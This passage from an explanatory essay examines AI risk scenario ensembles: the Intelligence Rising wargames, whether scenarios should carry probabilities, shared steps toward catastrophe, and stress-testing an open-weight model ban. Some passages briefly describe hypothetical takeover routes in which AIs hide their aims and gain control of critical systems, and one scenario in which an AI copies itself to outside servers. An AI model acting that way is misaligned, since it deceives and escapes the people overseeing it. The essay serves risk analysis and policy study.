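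Similarities between scenarios in different ensembles are weaker confirmation than they may seem, because the ensembles share some contributors. Hobbs and Docherty also contributed to the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, as did Kokotajlo and Lifland of the *AI 2027* team.

### Finding routes by playing games

An ensemble can contain only the routes its writers think of. Games can turn up others, because players react to moves that nobody planned. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

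Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. The teams compete to develop AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In each two-year turn, a team chooses two policy actions and which AI research to pursue, and it can keep these choices secret. A facilitator then works out what happens when all the teams' choices take effect at once.

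Several patterns recurred across the games. Companies nearly always raced each other when research was public, and often urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it themselves. Teams stole models and research secrets. Governments tended to react to problems that AI had already caused instead of preparing for the next ones. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and when they did, one of them usually broke the agreement. In almost every game, the facilitators explicitly offered teams the chance to delay releasing their most advanced AI over safety concerns, but no team took it.

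In quite a few games, the side that was losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw that these attacks often ruined games in which the leader had done strong work on safety. Someone listing the ways an AI could escape control might miss this route, because the AI need not be misaligned. The result is a war between humans, so it counts as a catastrophe only if the definition covers more than losing control to AI.

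How often something happened in these games is a poor guide to how likely it is in reality. Dice usually determined whether the final AI was safe, so the frequency of bad endings depended partly on the roll the rules required. If the rules made the AI safe on a roll of three or more, a third of rolls would end badly. Requiring a five or six would double that to two thirds.

The designers also built some of the patterns into the rules. They set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and then found that companies usually outpaced governments. They made AI improve faster than they expected in reality, though this turned out to be more accurate than they had intended. At least 39 of the 43 games included people working in, or training for, AI development or governance. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions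 and co-wrote the paper. They filled in report forms for only 17 games, so much of their account relies on memory.

The players' refusal to delay is harder to blame on the rules, since they could have chosen to delay. But they were trying to win a game, and nobody would die if their AI turned out to be unsafe.

### Should scenarios come with probabilities?

All three ensembles omit probabilities by design. The Centre for Future Generations considered including them but wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead to it, rather than about which one was most likely. The Government Office for Science argued that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty, in which people do not know the range of possible outcomes. Hobbs and colleagues thought the evidence too weak to rule out any of their scenarios or to say how likely each was.

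Scenario planners have often given similar advice. The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous in business after using it to cope with the 1973 oil crisis better than its rivals. Peter Schwartz, who later led scenario planning at Shell, warned in *The Art of the Long View* (1991) that people who see probabilities are tempted to take only the most likely scenario seriously. He also warned against writing exactly three scenarios, because readers tend to treat the middle one as the forecast. Readers may therefore favour one scenario even when the writers have not singled one out.

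In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say which were more likely. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that policymakers need probabilities to judge how serious a threat is. He argued that if experts did not provide them, people with less knowledge would have to guess.

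Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied the same year in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They argued that natural scientists can often base probabilities on repeated measurements, but nobody can do this for the future of society, which will happen only once and depends on people's choices. Assigning probabilities to that future would, in their view, make guesses look scientific.

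Later events gave Schneider's side some support. Researchers designed the RCP8.5 scenario to explore a future with very high emissions, and they didn't assign it a probability. In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained that many experts, policymakers and journalists had treated this unlikely future as what would happen without new climate policies.

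Readers of AI scenarios could easily do the same. Someone who assumes that the five British scenarios are equally likely will give Take-Off a 20% chance. The office also groups the scenarios by whether progress slows, continues or takes off, and someone who treats those three possibilities as equally likely will give Take-Off 33%. Neither reader has evidence for the figure, and because splitting a future into named cases makes it seem more likely, both may assign too little probability to futures that nobody described.

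The writers also hint at how likely their scenarios are. The British office expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated, yet in Open Frontier many companies and countries compete at the top. It must therefore consider that part of Open Frontier unlikely, but readers have to infer this and cannot tell how unlikely. Hobbs and colleagues reported that the experts they consulted expected AI's abilities in 2030 to match the scenarios in which progress slows or continues, although all of them considered a wide range of results plausible.

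Assigning a probability to each scenario would not be a good solution. The British scenarios are not mutually exclusive, since the future could begin like Slow Burn and end like Take-Off, and the OECD's scenarios do not cover every possibility. The probabilities for either set therefore need not add up to 100%, and it would be hard to say afterwards which scenario had come true.

Both problems disappear if forecasters estimate the probability of a clearly defined event, such as AI outperforming experts at nearly all cognitive tasks by 2030, because the event either happens or doesn't in every possible future. Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection still applies, because any estimate would be a matter of judgement. But a range such as 10–40%, with reasons, would be more informative to policymakers than no estimate, and harder to mistake for a measurement than a single figure.

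### Looking for shared steps

An ensemble without probabilities can still help readers find steps that many routes share. In both the British Take-Off and the AI takeover in the Centre for Future Generations' set, AI automates AI research, competition leads people to dismiss warnings, the AIs hide their aims, and people let them run critical systems. Each of these steps might be common to many routes.

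Two similar stories cannot establish that a step they share is necessary for catastrophe, especially when their writers know the same research. A better test is to try to write a believable route without that step. For example, hidden aims in AIs may not be necessary, because people could knowingly give AIs so much power that they could not take it back.

Comparing bad endings with good ones also helps. In the hopeful ending of Diplomacy, AI does much of the AI research, as it does before the takeover. But researchers learn to detect deception by AIs, and a treaty requires licensed companies to use approved alignment methods. In these stories, automated research leads to disaster only if people fail to solve alignment. Readers therefore need to estimate whether alignment can be solved in time, which the stories can't show because their writers chose the outcome.

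### Testing a policy in every scenario

Officials can also use an ensemble to *stress-test* a policy by asking how well it would work in each scenario. The table does this for an early US ban on releasing powerful open-weight models, using the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios.

| Scenario | Likely effect of the ban |
|---|---|
| Plateau | Could prevent the wave of cyberattacks, but might make useful AI less widely available |
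| Big AI | Strengthens the few companies that already dominate |
| Diplomacy | Changes little, because the United States and China later agree on a ban anyway |
| Arms race | Changes little, because China stops releasing its models anyway |
| Take-off | Fails to stop the spread of these models, because a Chinese company releases its own |

The ban does a lot of good in one ending, causes harm in others and often makes little difference. Better security at AI companies helps in more of the scenarios. In Diplomacy, an AI copies itself after its maker runs it on less secure outside servers, and in Arms race, Chinese spies steal American models. Theft of this kind was also among the most common events in Intelligence Rising. In the other three scenarios, better security does little good or harm.

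Even this policy has a possible drawback. If China could not steal the models, it might fall behind sooner and attack earlier, as losing teams did in the games.

Stress tests also miss the futures that an ensemble leaves out. The filter removed futures in which powerful open-weight models spread without large-scale misuse, which are the ones where a ban would do the most harm for the least benefit. Officials who test the ban only against the published scenarios may therefore judge it too favorably. They could correct this by writing the missing scenario themselves.

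When a policy helps in some scenarios and does harm in others, officials have to ask how likely those scenarios are, but a rough answer may be enough. A security programme that costs €2 billion and would prevent €100 billion of damage in only one type of future is worth the money if that future has more than a 2% chance. Someone who puts the chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% could agree to pay for it.
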